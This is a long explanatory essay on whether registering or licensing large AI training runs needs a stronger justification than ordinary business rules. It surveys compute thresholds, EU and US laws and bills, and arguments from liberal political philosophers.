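# How Strong a Justification Does Licensing or Registering Large AI Training Runs Need?

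## What registering or licensing a training run involves

Governments can oversee the development of large artificial intelligence models by requiring developers to register training runs or obtain licenses for them. A training run is the computation that produces a model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) on large amounts of data. A developer who must register a run has to tell the government about it but can proceed without consent. If a license is required, the run is illegal until the government grants one, and the government can refuse or later revoke it. The European Union already requires developers to report their largest models. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws, and by December 2026 members of the United States Congress had proposed several stricter bills.

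Registration and licensing rules take some freedom away from the people who build AI. The dispute is over whether these rules need a stronger justification than ordinary business regulation, and how far that depends on the importance of the freedom they restrict. A justification standard sets how important a rule's aim must be, how good the evidence for the rule must be, and how closely the rule must fit its aim for it to be legitimate.

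How much justification people expect for a rule varies a great deal. Cafés in England must keep chilled food at 8 °C or below. A sensible connection with food poisoning is enough to justify that rule, and hardly anyone thinks the government had to prove that 9 °C would make people ill or that no gentler rule would have worked. If the same government required a licence to print a newspaper, on the ground that false reports start riots and riots kill people, most people would want much more justification, even though the aim is at least as serious. They would start by asking for evidence that unlicensed papers do start riots and for an account of why the government could not simply prosecute incitement afterwards. They would also worry that the licensing officer would favour friends and punish enemies. People would expect more here because the rule restricts the freedom to publish and does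 so by making them ask permission first.

How strong a justification a rule about training runs needs depends on what the rule forbids, whom it applies to, and at what stage of a model's life it applies. Proposed schemes differ on all three, and calling them "licensing" obscures much of the difference.

### Training runs and training compute

A developer trains a language model on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, then software measures the error and makes a small correction to every parameter. This happens trillions of times. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides a model's life into development, which includes design, training and later enhancement, and deployment, when many copies of the finished model are in use. Training takes more computation than any other part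 of development, and the largest training runs use thousands of specialised chips in one or more big data centres.

Regulators focus on the computation used in training because they can control access to it. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to keep from anyone. Chips are physical objects, and very few firms carry out some of the steps in their supply chain. Sastry and colleagues point out that outsiders can also detect large clusters of chips and measure what they do. A developer knows roughly how much computation a run will use before it starts, but learns what the model can do only later. Regulators therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

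A rule of thumb gives the amount for a typical language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting the arithmetic. When the model makes a guess, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much again, so four more operations. Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

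6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

With 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run would last about 52 days. Its total is above the European Union's legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations but below California's threshold of 10²⁶, so the same run can carry legal duties in the EU and none in California. The developer would have to train this model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

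Whether a model crosses a threshold depends partly on which computation the law counts. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. If the invented model used 40 billion of its 400 billion, the same formula would give 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds. Developers also keep training a model after the first long run, for example with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and software rewards success. Another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of practice would bring the invented model to 1.06 × 10²⁶, above the higher threshold, but only under a law that adds the stages together. Drafters can therefore move a company in or out of a scheme by changing what counts, even if the threshold stays the same.

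### The ladder of measures

The possible duties run from telling the state about a run to not being allowed to do it at all.

| Measure | What the developer must do | How the developer breaks the law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the state that a large run is planned, under way or finished | By staying silent |
| Registration with conditions | Tell the state, and keep to standing duties such as a safety plan, audits and incident reports | By staying silent or neglecting a duty |
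| Licence to release | Obtain permission before offering the finished model to others | By releasing it without permission |
| Licence to train | Obtain permission before the run begins | By starting without permission |
| Limit or ban | Stay under a ceiling on compute, capability or speed of progress, or abstain altogether | By passing the ceiling, whatever precautions it has taken |

The biggest change comes between registration and licensing, because only licensing makes people wait for official approval. A café owner in England must register with the local council at least 28 days before opening, and the council cannot refuse. To sell wine, the same owner needs a licence, which the council can refuse. If the council loses the paperwork for both, the owner can still open the café but cannot sell wine, even if officials favour the application.

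Some schemes add a power to stop, which lets an official halt a particular run or release that would otherwise be lawful. Like a licence, it allows the state to prevent the activity, but the official has to act first, and the developer can carry on until the official finds a reason to intervene and issues an order. Several of the American proposals combine registration with a power of this kind, so it would be inaccurate to call them licensing schemes.

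The order of the ladder is rough, because how much a measure restricts developers depends on its terms as well as its type. Registration is close to a licence if an office can reject a filing as incomplete and the developer may not start until the office accepts it. A licence can be mild if officials must grant it to everyone who meets a short list of fixed conditions. A ceiling set far above any run that a company plans would hardly burden anyone this year, while registration that required expensive audits would burden developers.

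### Rules on training and rules on release

The law could regulate a model at at least three points: when the training run starts, when the company first uses the model internally, and when it releases the model to customers or the public. Most current proposals regulate release. One example is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rightly calls it a "full-on licensing regime", but describes the approval as applying to the release of an advanced model. By then the company has trained the model, paid for it and very possibly begun to use it.

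Internal use should be considered separately from release because a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, can use a new model for its own research long before any customer sees it. A rule that applies at release does not cover this use, but a rule that applies at first use, inside or outside the company, covers it without regulating the training run.

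The developer's loss also depends on whether the rule applies to training or to release. A release rule can delay or block the sale of a finished product, which officials can examine before they decide. A training rule stops work before anyone has seen the result, so officials must decide from plans, earlier models and the amount of compute. An argument for licensing release therefore does not by itself justify licensing training, which is easy to miss when both are called AI licensing.

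### Laws already passed

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a working register. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities, so the law presumes that it carries "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large harm across the Union's market. Article 52 gives the provider at most two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting when the model meets the threshold or when it becomes known that it will. The two weeks can therefore start during a run or before it. The invented model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP about two weeks into its seven-and-a-half-week run, but its developer would have known from the first budget that it would pass the threshold.

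The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission must also keep an up-to-date public list of models with systemic risk. A provider whose model is on the list must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider does not need consent to begin training or to release the model. The scheme is therefore registration with conditions, plus a power to restrict models or take them off the market. The Act applies to providers who put models on the Union's market or into service there, so even a notice due during training is about a planned release.

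The United States once had a rule that applied more directly to training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government if they were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reports covered the training itself, the security of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of safety tests. The order required only notice, so companies did not need permission to train. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and no federal duty to report training runs has replaced it.

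California, New York and Illinois acted next, with laws that *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), groups under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and must regularly send the state summaries of the risks they find in using their own models internally. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), points out that California and New York use revenue only to identify "large" developers. A small company that crosses the compute threshold still has the lighter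 duties.

Neither California's law nor New York's RAISE Act creates a register of training runs. California requires companies to publish documents and report on risks and incidents, but developers don't have to announce a run before it starts, and the state keeps no list of runs. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, comes closer. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers must file statements with it identifying themselves and their owners. The office would therefore have a list of companies, but a developer that has filed could begin five enormous runs in a year without separately notifying the office of any of them.

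A regulator with a list of companies knows whom to contact, but it needs a list of training runs to see what developers are preparing. Only the list of runs could support a later decision to stop one. Neither American state collects such a list, and the European notice covers only models intended for the EU market.

### Bills and proposals at the end of 2026

Licensing briefly had support around 2023. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that OpenAI then openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models. Federal policy later turned against regulation and even opposed state laws, and the remaining agreement centred on published safety frameworks. Against this trend, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in 2025 that would have made government testing compulsory but left training unrestricted. According to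 Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a compute threshold would have had to put their models through a Department of Energy programme before bringing them to market.

The next serious attempt was the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925 and its date as 23 July 2026. It exists in two versions, which are easy to confuse. The details of the July version appear in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and here the count includes later substantial modifications, so the invented model with its extra reinforcement learning would qualify if that practice amounted to one.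 The duties then rise with size:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report when it deploys a new model, and reports critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who keeps a public registry.
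- Above $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending, it must in addition retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed private assessor with access to its unredacted records.

This is registration with conditions, and once more the registry lists developers. The licences in the bill are for the assessors.

The July version would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could therefore halt a training run that had needed no permission to begin. The summary defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as fifty or more deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident to which the model materially contributes. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require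 a new finding. The Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. Breaching an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day.

Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed a revised version without Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July one. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three main federal proposals, with no binding federal safety standards, though it keeps a power to block dangerous models. It also leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covered.

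Schiff's MONITOR Act, whose announcement Targeted News Service carried on 3 December, is a form of licence to release. Independent verification organisations would assess advanced models, which could not be released without approval. In effect, the bill would put into law an approval process that the Trump administration already runs informally.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November 2026. The outline proposes minimum federal rules that states could add to, civil penalties, and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). A discussion draft followed within weeks. As Hashim and colleagues read it, government evaluators would work inside the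 companies and test models before internal or external deployment, models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release.

One clause in the draft belongs higher up the ladder. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to make companies state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, which include compute and the labour of AI systems that do research. The same clause would let the Center require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues take to mean that it could ban fully automated AI research. A training run could then be unlawful because it was too big or came too soon, even if nothing was wrong with the model itself. The Center would decide how tight the bounds are, so the draft's place on the ladder depends on decisions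 not yet made. Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency orders would be available almost at once.

None of the three main federal proposals had become law as of 4 December 2026. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none would make every large training run wait for a permit, although that requirement causes much of the controversy over licensing.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlines legislation on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control of the industry's overall pace. Companies would carry out a risk assessment each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. Through a defined administrative process, government could block releases that pose an unacceptable risk,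 and could also block "internal frontier training/deployments" on the same grounds (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The outline does not require companies to wait for approval before they start training, but it leaves open whether the administrative process would require officials to clear each assessment first, which would amount to a licence to train.

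Amodei's speed limit would instead impose a waiting period during which a much more capable new model could not help build its successors. The rule would restrict only this use of the model inside the company, not the training run that made it and not necessarily its sale. Stanton reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model before letting it do this kind of research. Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

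Other proposals set firmer limits. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as control over when AIs above a specified level of capability are created within a jurisdiction, and proposes domestic rules for it, which it describes as tentative. The strictest of these proposals is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, usually understood as AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

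Unlike a compute threshold, a ban of that kind regulates the result of training rather than the activity. The developer of the hypothetical model can calculate before training starts that the run will use 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it cannot calculate in the same way whether the model will exceed some level of capability. To keep a model from exceeding a capability limit, officials would have to either translate the limit into something they can check before a run starts, which in practice probably means compute again, or inspect models during training and stop the run if test results are too high.

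## Decide whether the state bears the burden of justification

When a government proposes to register or license large training runs, developers can reply that they were free to train models before and that the government has to show why that should change. Officials can answer that the developers are doing something dangerous and should show that it is safe. Each side wants the other to bear the burden of justification, because whoever bears it loses if neither side has a convincing argument. This can easily happen with training runs, since the arguments are often about models that do not exist yet.

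Many liberal philosophers hold a presumption of liberty, the view that the government must justify restrictions but people need not justify their freedom. The encyclopedia entry *Liberty, Presumption of* accepts two grounds for stopping an act: a rule already prohibits it, or it is likely enough to significantly harm someone else. The entry also contrasts laws that list what people may not do, and allow everything else, with laws that list what people may do, and prohibit everything else. A licensing requirement would prohibit large training runs by default, while a registration requirement would leave them permitted.

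Supporters of the presumption dislike that reversal in any field. The Cato Institute (2026) objects even to asking whether people should be "allowed" to start a business or enter a profession, because the word implies that a free person must ask for permission. Under a licensing rule, AI developers would literally have to ask the state for permission to train.

A contributor to Liberty Matters (2018), an online forum, puts the burden of justification on anyone who favours the option with less liberty, even if that option is already in force, and gives the minimum wage as an example. On this view, the European Union still has to defend its notice duty for large models, and someone who wants to repeal the duty does not have to prove anything first.

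### Mill on harm and trade

The best-known limit on state power comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Under his harm principle, society may use power over a person "against his will" only "to prevent harm to others". The person's own good is not a sufficient reason, and even harm to others is not always sufficient. Someone who wins a job hurts the other candidates, but Mill thinks society should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. So by Mill's principle, a government could defend a training licence on the grounds that it protects strangers from a weapon that a model would help someone build, but not on the grounds that it protects slower companies from a faster one.

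Mill did not apply the harm principle to business in the way that would seem to put a heavy burden on any rule about training. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* he writes that "trade is a social act". Whoever sells goods to the public affects other people's interests, so society has authority over the selling. Mill still favoured free trade, because he thought competition made goods cheaper and better. He thought restrictions on trade, "or on production for purposes of trade", were "wrong solely because they do not really produce the results" that the regulators want. In the same passage he treats the state's right to make rules against adulterated goods and dangerous workplaces as beyond dispute.

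Training a model in order to sell access to it is production for purposes of trade. If Mill is right, a company can object that a register will not work or costs too much, but not that it violates the liberty that *On Liberty* protects.

Mill makes an exception for rules meant to make a product hard or impossible to get, such as Maine's ban on selling alcohol, China's ban on importing opium, and limits on the sale of poisons. He says these rules raise a question about the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. A register hardly affects buyers, though a licence may delay them while officials examine the developer. Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence falls under the exception because it is meant to stop anyone from having the product, so the people with the strongest complaint would be those who wanted to use it.

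Mill also discusses the licensing of pubs. He would let only people of good conduct sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and he would revoke the licence if breaches of the peace kept happening there. He would not limit the number of pubs to reduce temptation, because that would inconvenience everyone on account of the few who drink too much. By analogy, his reasoning supports making a licence to train depend on the developer's safety record more than it supports capping the number of runs. The analogy is limited, because Mill's main complaint about capping pubs was that it treated working people as children, while a cap on training would be meant to protect third parties.

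Two of Mill's warnings apply to training rules of every kind. He wrote of taxes on alcohol that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" for those who cannot pay the higher price. Registration that requires an expensive audit could likewise shut out a small laboratory, even if no application is ever refused. He also thought the state's power to prevent crime "far more liable to be abused" than its power to punish, because officials can describe almost any freedom as making some crime easier. He still accepted some preventive rules, including a register of poison sales.

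Readers disagree about how strong a presumption against interference Mill gives business. Powers, Faden and Saghai (2012), in *Liberty, Mill, and the Framework of Public Health Ethics*, find three classes of liberty in his work. Some liberties, such as freedom of conscience, are immune from interference. Others have a presumption in their favour, which a strong enough interest of other people can defeat. Ordinary market freedoms have no presumption, and the state balances economic efficiency against public welfare. They argue that Mill treats the classes differently because he values liberty for the control it gives people over choices that shape a whole life, such as whom to marry or what profession to enter, and most market choices matter much less.

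Their reading fits the passage on trade well, but it slightly understates what Mill asks of the state. He also writes that "all restraint, quâ restraint, is an evil", and that leaving people to themselves is always better, other things being equal. So Mill does want a reason for a trade rule, though not an especially weighty one.

### Feinberg and Gaus on coercion

Joel Feinberg began with a broader presumption. In *Harm to Others* (1984), which is about what the state may make criminal, he advises legislators to leave people free rather than impose a duty on them, other things being equal. He calls this a "general presumption against coercion" in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*.

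The state usually meets this burden by showing harm. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) defines harm as a setback to someone's interests that also violates their rights. A person killed in an attack that a model helped to plan has been harmed in this sense, but a company that loses customers to a better model has not, because the loss doesn't violate its rights. Preventing such harm is always a relevant reason for a law, though other reasons may outweigh it. Feinberg adds further rules for harms that are only probable.

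Feinberg equates liberty with the absence of legal coercion, so on his view requiring registration or a licence reduces liberty, by an amount that depends partly on the penalty. Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* asks why Feinberg looked only at criminal law, when a court order or a tax can also stop people from doing what they want. Feinberg's answer was that criminal conviction brings condemnation and usually a serious penalty, so it differs from a tax in kind as well as in degree. If he is right, a training rule that could send executives to prison needs a stronger justification than one enforced by civil penalties, such as those in the outline of the SAFE AI Act.

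Gerald Gaus turned the idea that coercion has degrees into a general test. Gaus (2010), in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, argues that if the state respects people as free and equal, it must be able to justify its coercive laws to every one of them. Roughly, each person compares a proposed law with having no law on the subject, judging by their own values. If anyone who reasons well would rather have no law, the proposal fails. Here is an invented example with three people and three options:

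| Person | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Licence | Register | No rule |
| Hospital that uses AI | Register | Licence | No rule |
| Developer | Register | No rule | Licence |

All three prefer a register to no rule, so the state can justify a register to each of them. The developer prefers no rule to a licence, so the state cannot justify a licence, even though the other two would accept one. A more coercive law burdens people more, so more of them will prefer no law. This is why Gaus thinks more coercive laws need more justification.

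The test may be too strict to use. Shadd (2016), in *Why Nothing Is Justified by Justificatory Liberalism*, argues that reasonable people differ so much that no law could satisfy all of them. Suppose we add a fourth person to the example, a thoughtful libertarian who ranks "no rule" first. The register now fails too, and so would the rule that cafés must keep food cold. Gaus counts only objections that survive good reasoning, but the libertarian's seems able to.

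Others doubt that coercion has degrees at all. Mises Wire recounts Wilkinson's objection that a robber who mugs five people does not coerce them more if their wallets are full. Gaus replied by predicting that as tax rates rise, more people will evade taxes, and the state will spend more effort finding them and forcing them to pay.

By the same reasoning, a licence to train is more coercive than a register, even if the fine for breaking either rule is the same. Filing a notice takes a company little effort, so few would bother to hide a run. A company that expected officials to refuse a licence would have good reason to split the run into parts, undercount its computing operations or move abroad, and the government would then need to inspect data centres and trace chips. The amount of extra coercion depends on how often officials refuse licences.

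### Rawls's two levels

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls gives some freedoms more protection than others. His list of basic liberties includes freedom of conscience, thought and speech, the right to vote, and freedom from physical assault. The state may limit one of these only to protect basic liberties, not to promote economic growth. Rawls leaves some economic freedoms off the list, including unlimited freedom of contract and the right to own means of production.

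The state still needs to justify limiting a freedom that is not on the list. Rawls mentions a "general presumption" in favour of such freedoms, but Powers and colleagues take him to require only "good and sufficient reasons". They compare this to the standard in a civil court, where the side with the better evidence wins, however narrowly. They admit that one could also read Rawls as setting a somewhat higher standard.

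A data centre is a means of production, and a company that trains a model there is mostly using its equipment. On that description, Rawls would require good and sufficient reasons for either a register or a licence, and the licence would be harder to justify only because it is more burdensome. If some training counts as an exercise of free thought or speech, which are on Rawls's list of basic liberties, the government would need a much stronger justification for limiting it, and some aims would be ruled out altogether. The government could no longer limit that training to protect jobs or help national industry. It could still act against a danger of mass killing, because freedom from assault is also on the list.

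### Pettit on unchecked power

All of these writers treat legal restriction as a loss of freedom, even if sometimes a small one. Philip Pettit disagrees. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that people are free to the extent that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with their choices. The power matters even if its holder never uses it. A slave with a kind master may do as she likes, but she is unfree because she depends on his staying kind. A law can interfere with people without dominating them, as long as they control it together through institutions such as elections and courts.

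Pettit therefore has no reason to presume that a training rule takes freedom away. His concern about power does apply to developers, because a company whose model banks and hospitals come to rely on may gain power over people who have no say in what the company does, even if it behaves well. A register would at least let the public see where that power is building up. A licence would give the public more control, but it would also give an official power over the developer, which Pettit would accept only with strong checks on the official.

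Classical liberals regard this as a verbal trick. In Cato Unbound's *Liberal Republicanism, Moving Pictures, and Why Freedom Isn’t the Same as Goodness* (2010), Tom Palmer argues that Pettit has revived what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called positive liberty, on which a government can claim to free people by making them do what they "really" want. Pettit replies that his view differs because it requires the absence of domination. Palmer is right to be suspicious of officials who claim to know what people really want, but a government can defend a training rule without claiming that. It can accept that the developer sincerely wants to proceed and still argue that other people should not have to live at the developer's mercy.

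On Pettit's view, the government must still give reasons, because citizens who control a law will want to know what it is for. Unlike the presumption of liberty, his view also puts a burden of justification on the company.

### Objections to the presumption

Another contributor to Liberty Matters notes that Thomas Hobbes started from peace rather than liberty. For Hobbes, people had to obey the law and were free only where it set no rule. The contributor does not think any society treats liberty in general as the default, though some have very strong presumptions in favour of particular liberties.

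Gaus and his followers rely on a story by the philosopher Stanley Benn. Alan is sitting on a beach, splitting pebbles. Betty may ask him why, but he does not owe her a justification. If she handcuffs him to make him stop, she owes him one. The story seems to show that interference needs a justification but action does not.

Brennan and Freiman (2024), in *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, reply that the story works only because it leaves out everything except Alan's freedom. Any concern will have a presumption in its favour if a story makes it the only relevant one. They also reject experiments by Gaus and Shaun Nichols that were supposed to show that most people share the intuition. Their objection to the story is a good one, and a small change to the story supports it. If Alan's pebbles threw off sparks and the grass behind the beach were dry, Betty could reasonably ask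 him to explain himself before he carried on. People who want to license training believe that it poses a similar danger, so Benn's story cannot settle the argument with them.

In "What Rights Do We Have?", a chapter of his 1977 book *Taking Rights Seriously*, Ronald Dworkin went further and denied that people have any general right to liberty. He used "right" in a strong sense, to mean a claim to something that the government may not take away merely because most people would be better off. He thought nobody has a right of that kind to drive either way along a street, so the government "needs no special justification – but only a justification" for making Lexington Avenue one-way, as Powers and colleagues quote him.

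Dworkin thought people had strong rights to particular liberties, such as free speech. As *Does Ronald Dworkin Take Rights Seriously?* explains, he derived them from a right to equal concern and respect, not from the value of being free to do as one likes. Late in life he restated the theory and gave liberty its own principle, which *Liberty and personal responsibility in Dworkin’s theory of rights* describes as one of personal responsibility. On the earlier version, a developer who claims a strong right to train has to say what a licensing or registration rule does to the developer besides reducing freedom, such as suppressing an opinion.

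George Panichas, in *The Basic Right to Liberty* (1990), accepts Dworkin's argument against a right to do whatever one pleases. Such a right would cover pushing to the front of a queue for hot dogs, and it would give a mugger a complaint against a victim who held on to her bag. Panichas also rejects a narrower right to do anything that morality neither requires nor forbids, because what it covers depends on other rules. For example, if the speed limit falls from fifty to forty-five, the freedom to drive at fifty disappears.

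One of Panichas's examples suits AI particularly well. Suppose a city's laws do not mention street vendors. A shop owner may not beat up the vendors outside the shop, but it does not follow that the vendors have a right to sell there. Only the general rule against assault protects them. American federal law currently imposes no duty to report training runs. If Panichas is correct, this does not give developers a right to train without telling anyone, though they may be tempted to think it does.

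Defenders of the presumption could answer that they never meant to protect muggers. *Moralizing Liberty* takes this line, counting only morally permissible acts as part of liberty and arguing that no other idea of liberty can support the presumption. This deals with the mugger but makes the presumption less useful in hard cases. If a huge training run endangers strangers without good reason, it is wrong, and stopping it takes away no liberty in this sense. We therefore have to decide whether the run is permissible before we can tell whether the presumption protects it, and the two sides disagree about whether it is permissible.

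Douglas Husak raised a simpler problem in "The Presumption of Freedom" (1983). He asked what the presumption adds to the requirement that governments have some reason for restricting people, which hardly anyone rejects. If the presumption adds nothing, Dworkin and Hobbes can both accept it, and it does not help anyone decide whether to license training runs.

The presumption could add a tie-breaking rule that there should be no register if the arguments for and against it are equally good. It could also require the government to publish its reasons and evidence first, as a prosecutor presents a case before the defence replies. Both rules would be useful for AI, where the evidence is often thin and companies hold most of it. But neither requires the government's reasons to be especially strong, and the tie-breaking rule stops mattering once one side has a slightly better case.

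### Some reason or a much stronger one

Much of the confusion comes from failing to separate the claim that every restriction needs a reason from the claim that some restrictions need a much stronger reason than others. *Liberalism and Public Health Ethics* defines liberalism as the view that the state needs "strong justification" for infringing liberty, which suggests that any loss of liberty requires a strong reason. Dworkin accepts that every restriction needs a reason but reserves the higher standard for certain liberties, as does Rawls on Powers and colleagues' reading.

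Some simple arithmetic shows how different the claims are. Let B be the good that a rule does and C its cost, including the freedom that people lose. Nobody can measure these precisely, so the numbers are only an illustration. If the government just needs a sufficient reason, the rule passes when

B > C

If the rule restricts a specially protected liberty, the government has to clear a higher bar:

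B > k × C, where k is greater than 1

Say that a licence to train does 120 units of good and costs 100. It passes the ordinary test. If training is a protected liberty and k is 2, the licence would have to do more than 200 units of good, so it fails. A register that does 12 units of good and costs 5 passes both tests, because twice its cost is only 10. A mild rule can therefore survive a demanding standard, and finding out that a liberty is important does not by itself rule out every restriction on it. (Rawls's basic liberties are stricter than the formula, since some kinds of benefit would not count towards B at all.)

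The claim that every restriction needs a reason applies equally to training rules and to the rule about chilled food in cafés. Some libertarians demand a very strong reason for every restriction, but that doesn't set training rules apart either. If k were 10 for everything, a training register would be hard to justify, but so would the café rule, and the objection would no longer be about AI. Gaus's point about coercion gives a reason to be more careful with licences than with registers in every industry.

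Rules about large AI training runs need a stronger justification than ordinary business rules only if they restrict a liberty that deserves more protection than ordinary business freedom. Mill would ask whether the rules affect how people think and live, and Rawls would ask whether they limit one of the basic liberties on his list. A company that wants the higher standard has to name the liberty and explain how training exercises it. Showing that the rule is coercive is not enough, since all legal rules are.

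### A classical liberal case for some AI regulation

In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (Hyperdimensional, 2026), AI policy writer Dean Ball explains how someone who believes in limited government can support some state control of AI. Ball describes himself as a classical liberal in most ways that matter for policy, with a conservative side, and calls the state a "tragic necessity". He thinks that "almost every single idea in AI policy is bad" and opposes pauses and bans on AI development. His one exception is that he wants the state to help manage catastrophic risks, by which he means extreme damage from people misusing advanced AI.

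He gives four reasons:

- Catastrophes kill people and destroy things on a large scale.
- National defence is one of the main reasons for having a state in the first place.
- Companies have too little incentive to prevent a disaster bigger than themselves. If someone used a model from Anthropic to do $5 trillion of damage, a company worth $800 billion could not pay for it.
- The national security agencies will get involved anyway once models can serve as weapons, and they may try to keep the best AI for themselves.

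The first three arguments would be familiar to Mill or Feinberg, because they depend on harm to others and on what governments are for. The fourth is a different kind of argument, about what a law should be compared with. Gaus would have people compare it with having no law, but Ball thinks that option will not be available for long. He thinks the realistic alternative is a state that takes control in a panic, and that people who distrust the state should therefore define its role narrowly while they can.

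That argument needs evidence for its prediction, because a government could otherwise excuse almost any restriction by predicting a worse one. The prediction has some support here, because the Trump administration, which had turned federal policy against AI regulation, already runs an informal approval process for advanced models.

Ball would put private institutions between the government and the leading AI companies. In an earlier essay on Hyperdimensional (2025), he proposed that several private bodies, with government oversight, compete to certify developers. Companies could choose whether to join, and the existing liability system would remain as a backstop. Because a voluntary scheme forces no one to do anything, it hardly has to overcome a presumption of liberty, but it also cannot stop a reckless developer who stays out. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also uses private assessors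 but requires the largest developers to hire them, so it needs a justification that Ball's scheme does not.

Ball says that most libertarians who share his fear of state control have chosen to deny that the catastrophic risks exist. Denial is attractive because someone who accepts both the presumption of liberty and the harm principle can oppose every AI rule only by showing that AI will not do serious harm, or that the rules would not prevent it. Ball thinks it is getting harder to argue that AI will not do serious harm, because existing AI systems might already let attackers damage hospitals, banks and power plants.

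## Measure the liberty interest in training a large model

A liberty interest is the freedom a person or group stands to lose when a rule restricts them. A company arguing that a training rule should meet a stricter standard of justification could point to property and contract, choice of occupation, scientific inquiry, expression, association, or the public's access to AI models. Different people hold these liberties, and a register or a licence would affect each liberty differently.

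Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, gives a usable way to compare such interests. He judges a liberty by how much people need it to develop and use two abilities, which he calls moral powers. The first is the ability to form, revise and live by a view of what makes a life good. The second is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and keep to them. Freedom of conscience serves the first ability directly. Freedom to choose an occupation helps indirectly, since people whom the state assigns to jobs can make little use of their other freedoms.

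Each basic liberty also has what Rawls calls a central range, which the state must leave intact, though it may regulate the liberty outside that range. A rule that only one person may speak at a time regulates free speech, while a ban on arguing for socialism restricts it. By this distinction, a register that asks for the size and date of a training run would at most regulate a liberty. A licence could regulate or restrict one, depending on the grounds on which officials may refuse it.

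### Property and contract

The company that owns or rents the chips and its investors hold this interest. In *Are economic liberties basic rights?*, von Platz (2013) distinguishes four kinds of economic liberty: working, consuming, running a business and owning property. A training run involves the last two. Rawls protects personal property because people need some secure possessions to be independent and respect themselves. A student's own graphics card is therefore close to the core of the liberty, while a data centre is outside it because it is a means of production.

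In *Free Market Fairness* (2012), John Tomasi accepts Rawls's framework but argues that it should also protect the right to own productive property and the right to settle many of the terms on which one works. His main example is Amy, who dropped out of college, saved money and opened a dog-washing business. Running her own shop is central to the life she has chosen, so Tomasi thinks Rawls should protect it for the same reasons he protects her choice of occupation.

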